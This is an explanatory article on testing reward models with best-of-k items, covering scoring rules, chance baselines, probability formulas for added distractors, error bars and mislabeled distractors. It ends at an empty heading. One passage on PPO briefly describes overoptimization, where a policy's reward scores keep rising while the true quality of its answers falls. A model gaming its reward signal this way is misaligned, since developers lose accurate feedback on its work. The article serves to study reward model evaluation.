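# Reward model test items with one correct answer and several wrong ones

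## What a best-of-k item is and how it is scored

A reward model is a machine learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as the answer's score. The score stands in for people's judgement of how good the answer is, or whether it is correct, which is slow and expensive to collect. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use these scores to train their models and to choose among several answers. Errors in the scores affect both uses, so developers test reward models on prompts for which they already know which answer should score highest.

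A best-of-k item has k answers, one correct and k − 1 wrong. The reward model passes only if it scores the correct answer higher than every wrong one. The wrong answers are called distractors, as in a multiple-choice exam. The simplest test item, a pair item, has one correct answer and one wrong one and is scored the same way. Since late 2024, several benchmarks (standard sets of test items) have used three, nine or more wrong answers per item instead.

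### How a reward model learns, and what it is for

Reward models became widespread through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that made ChatGPT possible. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. The language model whose answers the reward model scores is called the policy. Developers now use other methods besides RLHF after a language model's initial training on text, but reward models remain central to RLHF.

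The preference data usually come in pairs. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the common procedure, in which a person sees a prompt with two answers and chooses one. Some projects have people rank four or more answers at once, and developers then split the ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four yields six pairs. To build the reward model, developers take a copy of a language model and replace its last layers, which predict the next piece of text, with a layer that outputs one number.

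A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects that number to the human choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

An answer that scores 2.1 should thus beat one that scores 0.3 about 86 percent of the time, and one that scores 2.4 about 43 percent of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average penalty, log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen))), over all the pairs. If people chose the answer that scores 2.1, the penalty is 0.15 when the rejected answer scores 0.3 and 0.85 when it scores 2.4.

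The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt would change no probability or penalty, so a score of 2.1 means nothing by itself, and these tests compare scores only within a prompt. The penalty also involves only two answers at a time, although a best-of-k item requires the correct answer to outscore all the wrong ones.

The plainest use of a finished reward model is best-of-N sampling. The developer draws N answers from the policy, has the reward model score each one, and keeps the answer with the highest score:

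kept answer = the answer i with the largest r_i, for i = 1, …, N.

The policy does not change. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) classes the method as a way of using more computation to answer. Developers also use a closely related method, rejection sampling, in which they train a model on the top-scoring answers.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm, and it does change the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the policy's parameters toward answers that score well. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, write the goal as

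maximize: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy, starting policy),

where x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy wrote, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The constant β sets the price of drifting away from the starting policy; Malik and colleagues used 0.05 in their main PPO experiments.

The penalty on divergence is needed because the score only approximates the quality of an answer. If a policy is optimized too far toward high scores, the true quality of its answers starts to fall while the scores keep rising. This is called overoptimization. It can also happen in best-of-N sampling, where the optimization pressure grows with N. The KL divergence from the original policy is then log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 3.2 for 64 answers and 5.9 for 1,024.

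Best-of-N sampling and PPO put different demands on a reward model. In best-of-N sampling, the user gets only the top-scored answer, so the order of the rest doesn't matter. In PPO, the scores of ordinary answers also affect training. Kim and colleagues argue on these grounds that best-of-N sampling benefits from precise ranking, while PPO needs a steady learning signal more than a strictly correct order. This difference also matters when choosing a scoring rule for test items.

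### Best-of-N sampling and best-of-k items

The literature makes it easy to confuse best-of-k test items with best-of-N sampling. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), for example, took the idea for its multi-answer test from best-of-N sampling and named the test "Best-of-N evaluation". But the two differ in who decides the mix of answers.

The builder of a best-of-k item includes exactly one correct answer and k − 1 wrong ones. A reward model whose scores carry no information therefore passes one item in k, or 12.5 percent of best-of-8 items. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes the answers, so the number of correct ones varies. If the policy solves a problem 60 percent of the time, picking at random among eight of its answers gives a correct one 60 percent of the time. If the policy never solves a problem, no reward model can help, because none of the answers are correct.

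Some benchmarks score reward models on randomly sampled answers. *AceMath* (2024) presents a mathematics benchmark with 64 candidate answers per problem, written by eight language models. The test draws eight of the 64 at random, has the reward model choose one, and records whether that answer solves the problem, averaging over 100 repetitions. One reward model, Internlm2-7b-reward, scored between 36.25 and 95.26 percent across the seven sets of problems. Much of such a spread can come from differences in how often the eight language models answered correctly, regardless of how well the reward model chose.

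Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, handled the difficulty by filtering prompts. For each prompt, they drew 32 answers from a single language model and checked every answer automatically. They removed prompts on which all the answers were right or all were wrong and, with some exceptions, those with fewer than 10 or more than 90 percent right. They plotted how often the reward model's top choice was correct as the number of answers, K, grew from 1 to 32. A larger sample is more likely to contain a correct answer, but also more likely to contain a wrong answer that the reward model overrates because of some flaw.

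Adding distractors to a best-of-k item never adds another correct answer, so it can only lower a reward model's score on the item or leave it unchanged. In best-of-N sampling, the score may rise with N because the extra samples may include correct answers.

### From one wrong answer to several

An example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) shows why one wrong answer may be too few. The prompt concerns the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment. A reward model named URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to the correct answer, which explains that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", which is wrong, and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence. The result of a pair item therefore depends on which wrong answer the test builder chose. The reward model passes by 0.01 points with the shorter one and fails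 with the longer one. It also fails an item that includes both, because the longer wrong answer scores higher than the correct one.

RewardBench (Lambert and colleagues, 2024) consists of pair items. Its 2,985 prompts cover chat, harder chat with trick questions, safety, and reasoning, and a reward model that scored at random would pass half of them. Kim, Kang and colleagues objected in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (October 2024) that the mathematics part makes only one comparison per problem and so captures only an isolated case. Their benchmark, RewardMATH, compares one correct solution with nine incorrect ones.

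Other groups also moved beyond the single pair at about the same time. RMB, by Zhou and colleagues, has a set of pairs and a set of lists, where each list has a prompt, one winner and at least two losers. The winner is the answer that GPT-4 rated higher, so it is not necessarily correct. RM-Bench, by Liu and colleagues, has three correct and three wrong answers per prompt, each set written in a concise version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with formatting. Comparing every correct answer with every wrong one gives nine comparisons, which lets them measure separately how the reward model does when the wrong answer has the more attractive style. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), by Frick and colleagues, contains samples of 32 answers to each of 2,555 prompts, and a separate collection of human preferences between pairs.

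RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, settled on one correct answer and three distractors.

| Benchmark | Answers per prompt | What counts | Score of a random guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 1 correct, 1 wrong | correct answer scores higher | 50% |
| RewardMATH | 1 correct, 9 wrong | correct answer beats all nine | 10% |
| RMB (list items) | 1 winner, 2 or more losers | winner beats every loser | 33% at most |
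| RM-Bench | 3 correct, 3 wrong | share of the nine comparisons won | 50% |
| PPE (sampled answers) | 32, in any mix | correctness of the top-scored answer | share of correct answers in the sample |
| RewardBench 2 | 1 correct, 3 wrong | correct answer beats all three | 25% |

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. Factuality (475 prompts) tests spotting errors of fact, and precise instruction following (160) tests constraints such as answering without the letter u. Mathematics has 183 prompts. Safety (450) tests when to comply with a request and when to refuse, and focus (495) tests whether an answer stays on the question. These five domains contain 1,763 best-of-4 items. The sixth domain, ties (102), has its own scoring rule because its prompts have several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. About 70 percent of the prompts come from real conversations between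 people and chatbots, and earlier benchmarks had not used them.

The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, regardless of how many items each domain has. One item on precise instructions therefore counts about three times as much as one on focus.

Malik and colleagues prefer a guessing score of 25 percent to one of 50 for two reasons. They want developers to have headroom to keep improving their reward models step by step, and they want scores to stay robust when a reward model performs close to the guessing level, as can happen in the harder domains.

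The extra wrong answers create headroom because each one is another chance for a reward model to fail. The lower score from guessing does not add headroom, since a perfect model gets 100 percent in either format. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, one of the better reward models in the paper, passed 40.3 percent of the items on precise instructions. With four answers per item, that is about 15 points better than guessing and about 60 points below a perfect score. Malik and colleagues give no calculation for their point about robustness.

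### Three scoring rules

When an item has more than one distractor, the correct answer can outscore some of them but not all, and a tester has to decide how to score that result. Let s₀ be the score of the correct answer and s₁, …, s₍k−1₎ the scores of the distractors, with no two scores equal for now.

**Best-of-k accuracy** gives an item 1 if s₀ is greater than every sⱼ, and 0 otherwise. Zhou and colleagues write it as a product,

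[s₀ > s₁] × [s₀ > s₂] × … × [s₀ > s₍k−1₎],

where each bracket is 1 if the comparison holds and 0 if it does not. A single zero makes the whole product zero. The benchmark score is the average over all items.

**Mean pairwise accuracy** replaces the product with an average:

([s₀ > s₁] + [s₀ > s₂] + … + [s₀ > s₍k−1₎]) / (k − 1).

Kim and colleagues (2025) call the same rule "matrix", after the table of comparisons in RM-Bench. For an item with n correct and m wrong answers, the result is the share of the n × m comparisons in which the correct answer gets the higher score.

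**Reciprocal rank** depends on where the correct answer falls when all k answers are sorted by score, highest first. Its rank is 1 plus the number of distractors that score higher than s₀, and the item gets 1/rank. RewardMATH also uses the average of this value, the mean reciprocal rank, because checking only whether the correct solution comes first is fairly strict, according to its project page.

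Suppose a reward model gives the correct answer in a best-of-4 item a score of 2.1 and the distractors scores of 2.4, 0.3 and −1.0. Best-of-k accuracy is 0 because one distractor scores higher than the correct answer. Mean pairwise accuracy is 2/3 because the correct answer scores higher than two of the three distractors. The reciprocal rank is 1/2 because the correct answer ranks second.

For an item with one correct answer, all three values depend only on the rank. With four answers there are four possible cases:

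| Rank of the correct answer | Best-of-4 accuracy | Mean pairwise accuracy | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Average of the four rows | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.52 |

The bottom row is the chance baseline, the expected score of a reward model whose scores carry no information. Such a model is equally likely to rank the correct answer in any of the k places, so the baseline is the average of the column. This is 1/k for best-of-k accuracy, 1/2 for mean pairwise accuracy regardless of k, and (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k)/k for reciprocal rank. With ten answers, as in RewardMATH, the three baselines are 0.1, 0.5 and about 0.29.

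Reciprocal rank needs the most caution. With four answers, its random-guessing baseline is close to that of mean pairwise accuracy, but it falls as the number of answers grows. The score can also never reach zero. A mean reciprocal rank of 0.5 is slightly below guessing on best-of-4 items and well above guessing on best-of-10 items.

Best-of-k accuracy measures how often the reward model picks the correct answer out of the whole set. Mean pairwise accuracy measures how often the correct answer beats a single distractor drawn at random. Reciprocal rank measures how near the top the correct answer came, with most of the credit going to the first two places.

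On pair items, the choice of scoring rule doesn't affect how reward models rank. Best-of-k accuracy equals mean pairwise accuracy, and reciprocal rank is the same number rescaled to run from 1/2 to 1. With three or more answers, the rules can rank two reward models in opposite orders. For example, reward model A might place the correct answer first in half of all best-of-4 items and last in the other half, while reward model B always places it second. A scores higher on best-of-4 accuracy (0.5 to 0) and reciprocal rank (0.625 to 0.5), but lower on mean pairwise accuracy (0.5 to 0.67). A developer who wants a reward model for best-of-N sampling might reasonably choose A, since B would have picked a wrong answer every time.

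None of the rules depends on the size of the margins. If the distractor that scored 2.4 in the worked item had scored 24, all three results would have stayed the same, but the Bradley–Terry penalty for that comparison would have risen from 0.85 to 21.9.

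## Probability theory: what adding wrong answers does to a score

Suppose a reward model scores the correct answer above a wrong one in 80 percent of pairs, and is then tested on best-of-4 items, which have one correct answer and three wrong ones. To get an item right, it must score the correct answer above all three. If these comparisons were independent, each with an 80 percent chance of success, its expected accuracy would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2 percent. More generally, for a mean pairwise accuracy of q, the same assumption gives a best-of-k accuracy of q^(k−1).

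The rule fails for a reward model that scores at random. Such a model scores the correct answer above any given wrong one half the time, so q is 0.5. On best-of-4 items, the rule therefore predicts an accuracy of 0.5³, or 12.5 percent, but the chance baseline is 25 percent. On best-of-10 items, the rule predicts 0.2 percent, and the baseline is 10 percent.

Multiplying the separate probabilities of winning each comparison works only if the comparisons are independent, and these all share the correct answer's score. If the correct answer beats the first distractor, its score is probably high, so it will probably beat the next one too. With random scores, the correct answer beats the first distractor with probability 1/2. If it does, it beats the second with probability 2/3, and if it beats both, it beats the third with probability 3/4. The product is 1/4, which is the chance that the correct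 answer has the highest of four random scores.

### Multiply within a prompt, then average

The repair is to multiply separately for each prompt. Fix a prompt and the score of its correct answer, and let C be the probability that this score exceeds the score of one wrong answer drawn at random from a large pool. Further draws are independent of each other once the correct answer's score is fixed, so the correct answer beats k − 1 of them with probability C^(k−1). Hence

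q = average of C over prompts,

best-of-k accuracy = average of C^(k−1) over prompts.

The result comes from work on classifiers, programs that assign one of several labels to an input. Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2017) proved it in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems* for cases such as a face recognition system whose list of people grows. In this example, the photo corresponds to the prompt, the right name to the correct answer, and the other names to the distractors. The proof requires that each name's score not depend on which other names are on the list. A reward model that scores each answer separately meets this condition, but a language model that reads all the answers together before rating them may not.

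For a reward model that scores at random, C is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average of C^(k−1) is 1/k, the chance baseline. The rule q^(k−1) is exact only if C is the same on every prompt. In all other cases with three or more answers it is too low, because the average of a power is larger than the power of the average. For three answers the shortfall has a simple form:

best-of-3 accuracy = q² + variance of C.

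So if two reward models have the same pairwise accuracy, the one whose performance varies more from prompt to prompt scores higher on best-of-3 items.

A benchmark of pair items records only one win or loss per prompt, so it cannot measure how C, the probability that the correct answer outscores a randomly drawn wrong one, varies across prompts. If one reward model has C = 0.8 on every prompt, and another has C = 1 on 80 percent of prompts and C = 0 on the rest, both score 80 percent on pairs. On best-of-4 items, the first scores 51.2 percent and the second still scores 80 percent.

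Going from many distractors to fewer is easier. Suppose the correct answer in a best-of-k item beat b of its k − 1 distractors. A smaller item with j answers keeps the correct answer and a random j − 1 of those distractors, and the reward model passes it if all the distractors kept are among the b beaten ones. The probability is

(number of ways to choose j − 1 from b) / (number of ways to choose j − 1 from k − 1).

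In RewardMATH, a reward model that scores the correct solution above only eight of the nine wrong ones fails the item. It would still pass 8/9 of the pairs made from that item and 56/84, or two thirds, of the best-of-4 items. Averaging the formula over all problems gives the expected score at every smaller k without running the model again. If the builder of a benchmark with ten answers per prompt publishes the ranks, readers can therefore compute its best-of-4 and pair scores.

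Predicting a score with many distractors from a score with few takes guesswork. If the correct answer beat every distractor in an item, the naive estimate of C is 1, which predicts a pass however many distractors are added. Zheng and colleagues developed a method that avoids this problem, and *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes* (Slavutsky and Benjamini, 2020) later introduced another. In simulations that extrapolated from 100 or 500 labels to 2,000, the later method had a median error below 5 percentage points in almost all settings. But it started from at least 99 distractors per case, and a best-of-4 item has three. Without further assumptions, if the distractors come from the same pool, the best-of-10 score can lie anywhere between the cube of the best-of-4 score and the best-of-4 score itself. A reward model that passes 55 percent of best-of-4 items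 could therefore pass anywhere from 17 to 55 percent of best-of-10 items.

### Limits that hold for any set of distractors

Test builders don't always draw wrong answers at random. If they put one subtle error and two obvious ones in every item, for example, the formula with C^(k−1) no longer applies, but counting lost comparisons still gives limits on the score.

Consider 100 best-of-4 items, which contain 300 comparisons. A reward model with a pairwise accuracy of 80 percent loses 60 of them. Each failed item contains at least one lost comparison and at most three, so the model fails at least 20 items and at most 60. Its best-of-4 accuracy lies between 40 and 80 percent. For any k, the average number of lost comparisons per item is (k − 1)(1 − q), and the same argument gives

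1 − (k − 1)(1 − q) ≤ best-of-k accuracy ≤ q.

When the left side is negative, the lower limit is zero.

| Mean pairwise accuracy | Possible best-of-4 accuracy | Possible best-of-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40–80% | 0–80% |
| 90% | 70–90% | 10–90% |
| 95% | 85–95% | 55–95% |
| 99% | 97–99% | 91–99% |

Two reward models with different flaws could score at opposite ends of the 40–80 range. The first lacks the knowledge to recognize the correct answer on 20 of the 100 prompts. It ranks that answer last on those prompts, losing all three comparisons, but makes no mistakes elsewhere, so it scores 80 percent. The second has the knowledge it needs but scores long answers too high, and 60 of the prompts have a single long distractor. It loses one comparison on each of those prompts and scores 40 percent. Both models lose 60 of the 300 comparisons, so they have the same mean pairwise accuracy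 of 80 percent.

The 40 percent depends on how the builder placed the long distractors. Suppose instead that each of the 60 prompts had a large pool of wrong answers, a third of them long, and the builder drew three at random. Some items would get two or three long distractors, and others would get none. The reward model would pass the items with none, which make up 8/27 of the 60. Its total score would rise to about 58 percent, while its pairwise accuracy would stay at 80 percent.

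Publishing both scores lets a reader tell these cases apart. Dividing (k − 1)(1 − q) by the share of failed items gives the average number of distractors that beat the correct answer when the reward model fails. This average is 3 for the model that lacks knowledge and 1 for the model that overrates length. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, reports both kinds of accuracy on sets of four responses.

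The counting argument can also be used in reverse, to bound pairwise accuracy from a score. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 40.3 percent on precise instructions in the tests by Malik and colleagues, so its pairwise accuracy on those items was between 40.3 and 80.1 percent.

A similar limit applies to best-of-N sampling. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyzes a verifier that accepts or rejects each of N sampled answers, and the system then submits one of the accepted answers at random. False acceptances lower the success rate by at most N times their average rate, compared with a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer. At a false acceptance rate of 0.5 percent, the loss is at most 4 percentage points with eight samples, but with 200 samples the limit is 100 points, which is uninformative.

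### A formula for normally distributed scores

A range of 40 to 80 percent is too wide to be very useful, and narrowing it to one number requires an assumption about the scores. Psychologists made one long ago for experiments where a person must say which of several intervals contained a faint signal. They treat each interval as producing a number in the person's mind. The numbers from the empty intervals follow a normal distribution, the number from the interval with the signal follows the same distribution shifted upward, and the person picks the interval with the largest number. The size of the shift, in standard deviations, is called the separation, or d′ (read "d prime"). A best-of-k item has the same structure, with the correct answer as the signal.

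Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), in *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*, evaluated the probability of a correct choice among k alternatives as

P = ∫ φ(z − d′) Φ(z)^(k−1) dz,

where the integral runs over all real z, φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the correct answer has score z, each distractor falls below it with probability Φ(z), and all k − 1 do so with probability Φ(z)^(k−1). The factor φ(z − d′) weights each z by how often the correct answer gets that score. The formula is the average of C^(k−1) again, with C = Φ(z).

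Numerical integration gives these values:

| Separation d′ | Pair (k = 2) | Best-of-4 | Best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.5 | 63.8% | 39.3% | 19.9% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 55.2% | 34.1% |
| 2 | 92.1% | 82.3% | 67.4% |

At a separation of 1, the rule q^(k−1) predicts 44 percent for best-of-4 items and 8 percent for best-of-10 items, so its error grows quickly with k. The reward model that scores 80 percent on pairs has a separation of about 1.19 under this assumption, and should pass about 61 percent of best-of-4 items and 40 percent of best-of-10 items.

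The number of distractors also affects how far apart reward models score. In the table, increasing the separation from 1 to 2 raises the pair score by 16 points, the best-of-4 score by 27 and the best-of-10 score by 33, so extra distractors widen the gap between these models. Increasing it from 0 to 0.5 raises the three scores by 14, 14 and 10 points, so the gap between very weak reward models is smaller with nine distractors than with one. A wider gap is not necessarily easier to detect, because the standard error also changes with k.

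Each additional distractor matters less than the one before. *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals* (Green and Dai, 1991) shows that Φ((d′ − m)/σ) reproduces the integral to within a quarter of a percentage point, with constants m and σ that depend only on k. A reward model passes about half the items when its separation, d′, equals m, which is 0.84 with 4 answers, 1.35 with 8, 1.73 with 16, 2.33 with 64 and 3.24 with 1,000. Going from 4 answers to 8 raises the required separation by half a standard deviation, while going from 64 to 1,000 raises it by only 0.9.

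For converting a published score, a pocket calculator is enough. Smith (1982), in *Simple algorithms for M-alternative forced-choice calculations*, proposed

d′ ≈ K · ln[(k − 1)P / (1 − P)], with K = 0.86 − 0.085 · ln(k − 1).

The error in the corresponding probability stays below 0.02 for 2 to 11 alternatives and separations up to 3. The Skywork model's 40.3 percent converts to a separation of 0.54, which corresponds to about 65 percent accuracy on pairs. By itself, the counting argument places pair accuracy only between 40.3 and 80.1 percent.

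Such conversions are accurate only if the same separation applies to every prompt, and real prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose the separation is 0 on half of them and 2 on the other half. The reward model scores 71 percent on pairs and 54 percent on best-of-4 items. A model with the same pair score but a constant separation of 0.79 scores 48 percent on best-of-4 items. With ten answers, the first model scores 39 percent and the second about 27 percent. Converting from pair scores therefore tends to underestimate best-of-k accuracy when difficulty varies a lot and the distractors are random draws. Choosing distractors because they fool reward models pushes the error toward overestimation.

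### When more distractors reverse the order of two models

Under the equal-variance normal assumption, the number of distractors, k, never changes which of two reward models ranks higher, because the model with the larger d′ has a higher probability of passing at every k. A benchmark builder could then choose k based only on the size of the gaps it produces between models' pass rates. The ranking is also independent of k for other distributions, including heavy-tailed ones, as long as the two models' scores have the same shape and spread and differ only in the separation between correct and wrong answers.

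Reversals are possible when the models differ in some other way. Suppose one reward model has C = 0.8 on every prompt, and a second has C = 1 on half of the prompts and C = 0.5 on the other half. The first model leads by 80 percent to 75 percent on pairs and by 64 to 62.5 on best-of-3 items. The second model leads by 56 to 51 on best-of-4 items and by 50 to 13 on best-of-10 items.

Zheng and colleagues' formula shows where this comes from. Let D(u) be the share of prompts on which C is at most u. Then

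best-of-k accuracy = 1 − (k − 1) ∫ D(u) u^(k−2) du,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The function D does not depend on k. The weight u^(k−2) is constant for pairs, but with many distractors nearly all of it lies close to u = 1. A large k therefore mostly measures the share of prompts on which the reward model almost never prefers a wrong answer. If one model's D is below another's at every u, it ranks higher at every k. If the two curves cross, the order may depend on k.

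Differences in the distribution of scores can make the curves cross. The table compares two pairs of invented reward models:

| Reward model | Pair | Best-of-4 | Best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal scores, equal spread, separation 1 | 76.0% | 55.2% | 34.1% |
| Normal scores, correct answers twice as spread out as wrong ones, separation 1.5 | 74.9% | 62.1% | 50.4% |
| Normal scores, equal spread, separation 2.3 | 94.8% | 87.7% | 76.0% |
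| Gives 1 wrong answer in 25 an extreme score, otherwise perfect | 96.0% | 88.5% | 69.3% |

The separation in the second row is measured in standard deviations of the wrong answers' scores. The reward model in that row gives some correct answers very high scores and others very low ones. A very high score beats nine distractors about as often as it beats one, so the model gains on the one it is compared with as k grows. The model in the last row has a heavy upper tail in its scores for wrong answers. With one distractor, an item rarely includes a wrong answer that the model overrates. With nine, 31 percent of items include at least one, and the model falls behind the one it is compared with.

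The ranking of two reward models can also change because the added distractors are of a different kind. Suppose the first model beats ordinary distractors 90 percent of the time and long, well-formatted ones 50 percent of the time, while the second beats them 85 and 80 percent of the time, respectively. The first model is better on pairs with ordinary distractors. On items with one distractor of each kind, the first can pass at most 50 percent, while the second must pass at least 65 percent, by the counting argument. This reversal comes from the content of the added distractor, so a pair benchmark built from long, well-formatted distractors would also rank the second model higher.

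Recommender systems offer a close parallel, which has been studied with proofs and real data. A recommender ranks thousands of films or products, and a tester checks how high it placed the one item the user chose. To save computing time, testers often rank that item against only a small random sample of the others. *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)*, by Krichene and Rendle, shows that sampling can change which recommender scores better, even when the scores are averaged over unlimited repetitions.

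Their example has 10,000 items and five test cases. Recommender A places the right item at rank 100 in all five. Recommender C places it at ranks 2, 212, 743, 1,548 and 5,342. Average precision equals reciprocal rank when there is one right item. On the full catalogue, C has the higher average precision, 0.101 compared with 0.010 for A. With 99 sampled wrong items, A has the higher score, 0.630 compared with 0.325 for C.

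The best-of-k score follows from the same ranks. If the right item has rank r among n, a random wrong item falls below it with probability 1 − (r − 1)/(n − 1), which is C in the notation used earlier. Raising this to the power k − 1 and averaging over the five cases gives:

| Answers in the item | Recommender A | Recommender C |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.0% | 84.3% |
| 4 | 97.1% | 68.7% |
| 100 | 37.3% | 22.2% |
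| 500 | 0.7% | 19.0% |

Recommender A is consistently good but never excellent, which shows only when there are many competitors. A tester who used four answers per item would confidently choose A. Collecting more test cases of the same kind would only make the tester more confident, because the mistake comes from bias rather than random error.

Mean pairwise accuracy, which the recommender literature calls AUC (the area under the ROC curve), is the exception, because its expected value is the same for any number of sampled wrong items. The longer version of the paper, *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation*, also proves that with a single sampled wrong item, every reasonable metric ranks the recommenders in the same order as AUC. Pair items are therefore a poor guide to performance at the top of a long list. In an experiment with film ratings, Krichene and Rendle found that sampled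 versions of metrics that emphasize the top ranks would have ranked the worst recommender first. They advise testers to avoid sampling where possible and otherwise to correct for it, for instance by scaling the observed rank up to the size of the catalogue before applying the metric.

The parallel is limited because a recommender has a fixed catalogue, while a reward model has no full list of wrong answers. A best-of-4 benchmark therefore has no exact score to approximate. The nearest equivalent to the catalogue's size is the number of answers a developer will sample in use. *ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that results with few samples generally cannot be used to predict results with many. A developer who plans to pick from 64 answers has some reason to prefer ten-answer items to pairs, but neither format establishes which reward model will do better at 64.

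### Distractors that are in fact correct

So far we have assumed that every distractor is wrong, but test builders can mislabel a correct answer as a distractor. Each extra distractor makes such an error more likely. If 5 percent of distractors are correct and the errors are independent, the share of items with k answers that contain at least one error is 1 − 0.95^(k−1). This is 5 percent for pairs, 14 percent for best-of-4 items and 37 percent for best-of-10 items.

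The errors lower the highest score a reward model can honestly earn. If a perfect reward model failed every faulty item, the ceiling would be 85.7 percent with four answers and 63.0 percent with ten. That is too pessimistic, because a perfect model would rank all the correct answers above the wrong ones, and the answer labeled correct would sometimes come first among them. If the order among correct answers is random and the distractor error rate is p, the ceiling is

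(1 − (1 − p)^k) / (k · p).

| Share of distractors that are correct | Answers per item | Faulty items | Highest expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.0% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 4 | 3.0% | 98.5% |
| 1% | 10 | 8.6% | 95.6% |
| 5% | 2 | 5.0% | 97.5% |
| 5% | 4 | 14.3% | 92.7% |
| 5% | 10 | 37.0% | 80.3% |

To keep the ceiling at 95 percent, a builder can tolerate errors in about 10 percent of distractors in pair items, 3.4 percent in best-of-4 items and 1.1 percent in best-of-10 items. Tripling the number of distractors from three to nine cuts the tolerable error rate to about a third. Some of the apparent room for improvement on harder items may come from these errors. If 5 percent of the distractors in ten-answer items were mislabeled, a reward model scoring 80 percent would already be at the ceiling.

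A score well above the ceiling would also be a warning sign. It would mean the reward model can distinguish the labeled answer from other correct answers, perhaps because one language model wrote all the labeled answers and another wrote the distractors.

As with the comparisons, the result depends on whether labeling mistakes are independent. They may cluster on ambiguous prompts, where several answers are defensible. If 5 percent of distractors are mislabeled, the share of faulty best-of-10 items could range from 5 percent, if every faulty item has all nine distractors mislabeled, to 45 percent, if no item has more than one mistake. Mean pairwise accuracy does not compound these mistakes as distractors are added. A perfect reward model wins half of its comparisons with mislabeled distractors, so at a 5 percent error rate its ceiling is 97.5 percent for any k.

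Adding distractors does not increase errors in the answer labeled correct, because each item has only one such answer. If that answer is wrong in 2 percent of items, this makes 2 percent of items faulty whether they have one distractor or nine. A builder with limited time for checking should therefore spend more of it on the distractors as k grows.

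## Sampling statistics: chance baselines and error bars

A benchmark score comes from a limited set of prompts, and another set of the same kind would give a slightly different score. The standard error measures how large that difference typically is. For items that a reward model either passes or fails, it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share of items passed and n is the number of items. With enough items, an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score contains the true value about 95 percent of the time. The true value here means the score on an unlimited supply of similar prompts, which is how Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, frames the problem. Miller recommends printing the standard error next to every score.

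Malik and colleagues expect a lower chance baseline to make scores near it more robust, but a lower baseline doesn't tighten error bars in general. The formula for the error uses the score itself, not the baseline, and the error is largest at a score of 50 percent. Switching from pairs to best-of-4 items therefore moves a random guesser's score away from 50 percent, but moves a good reward model's score toward it.

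The table shows this for 1,000 items, assuming normally distributed scores with equal spread. The figure after ± is one standard error, in percentage points.

| Separation | Pair score | Best-of-4 score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random scores) | 50.0 ± 1.6 | 25.0 ± 1.4 |
| 1.19 | 80.0 ± 1.3 | 61.1 ± 1.5 |
| 2 | 92.1 ± 0.9 | 82.3 ± 1.2 |

For the model that scores 80 percent on pairs, the harder format widens the error bar by about a fifth.

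Near the baseline, Malik and colleagues are right. On 160 pair items, a weak reward model with a separation of 0.5 should score 63.8 percent, which is 3.5 standard errors above the baseline, using the standard error of a random guesser. On 160 best-of-4 items, it should score 39.3 percent, or 4.2 standard errors above. Using ten answers per item brings no further gain, because the expected score of 19.9 percent is also 4.2 standard errors above the baseline.

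### Correcting for chance

A common way to compare formats with different baselines is to rescale the scores so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect model gives 1:

corrected score = (p − c)/(1 − c),

where c is the chance baseline. The standard error has to be divided by 1 − c too. With 1,000 items, the 80 percent on pairs becomes 60 ± 2.5, and the 61.1 percent on best-of-4 items becomes 48 ± 2.1.

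The best-of-4 bar is now the narrower one, but the score has shrunk as well. Both scores are between 23 and 24 standard errors above chance, so the narrower bar does not mean greater precision. Within one benchmark, the correction only changes the units, so it cannot affect whether the difference between two models is significant.

The corrected score equals the share of items on which the model knows the answer only if the model guesses at random on all the others. Under that assumption, a reward model that knew 60 percent of the answers would score 80 percent on pairs and 70 percent on best-of-4 items. For the same pair score, the normal model predicts only 61 percent on best-of-4 items. Reward models usually have partial information about an answer, which is more useful against one distractor than against three. Corrected scores from different formats are therefore not comparable either.

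### Precision about separation

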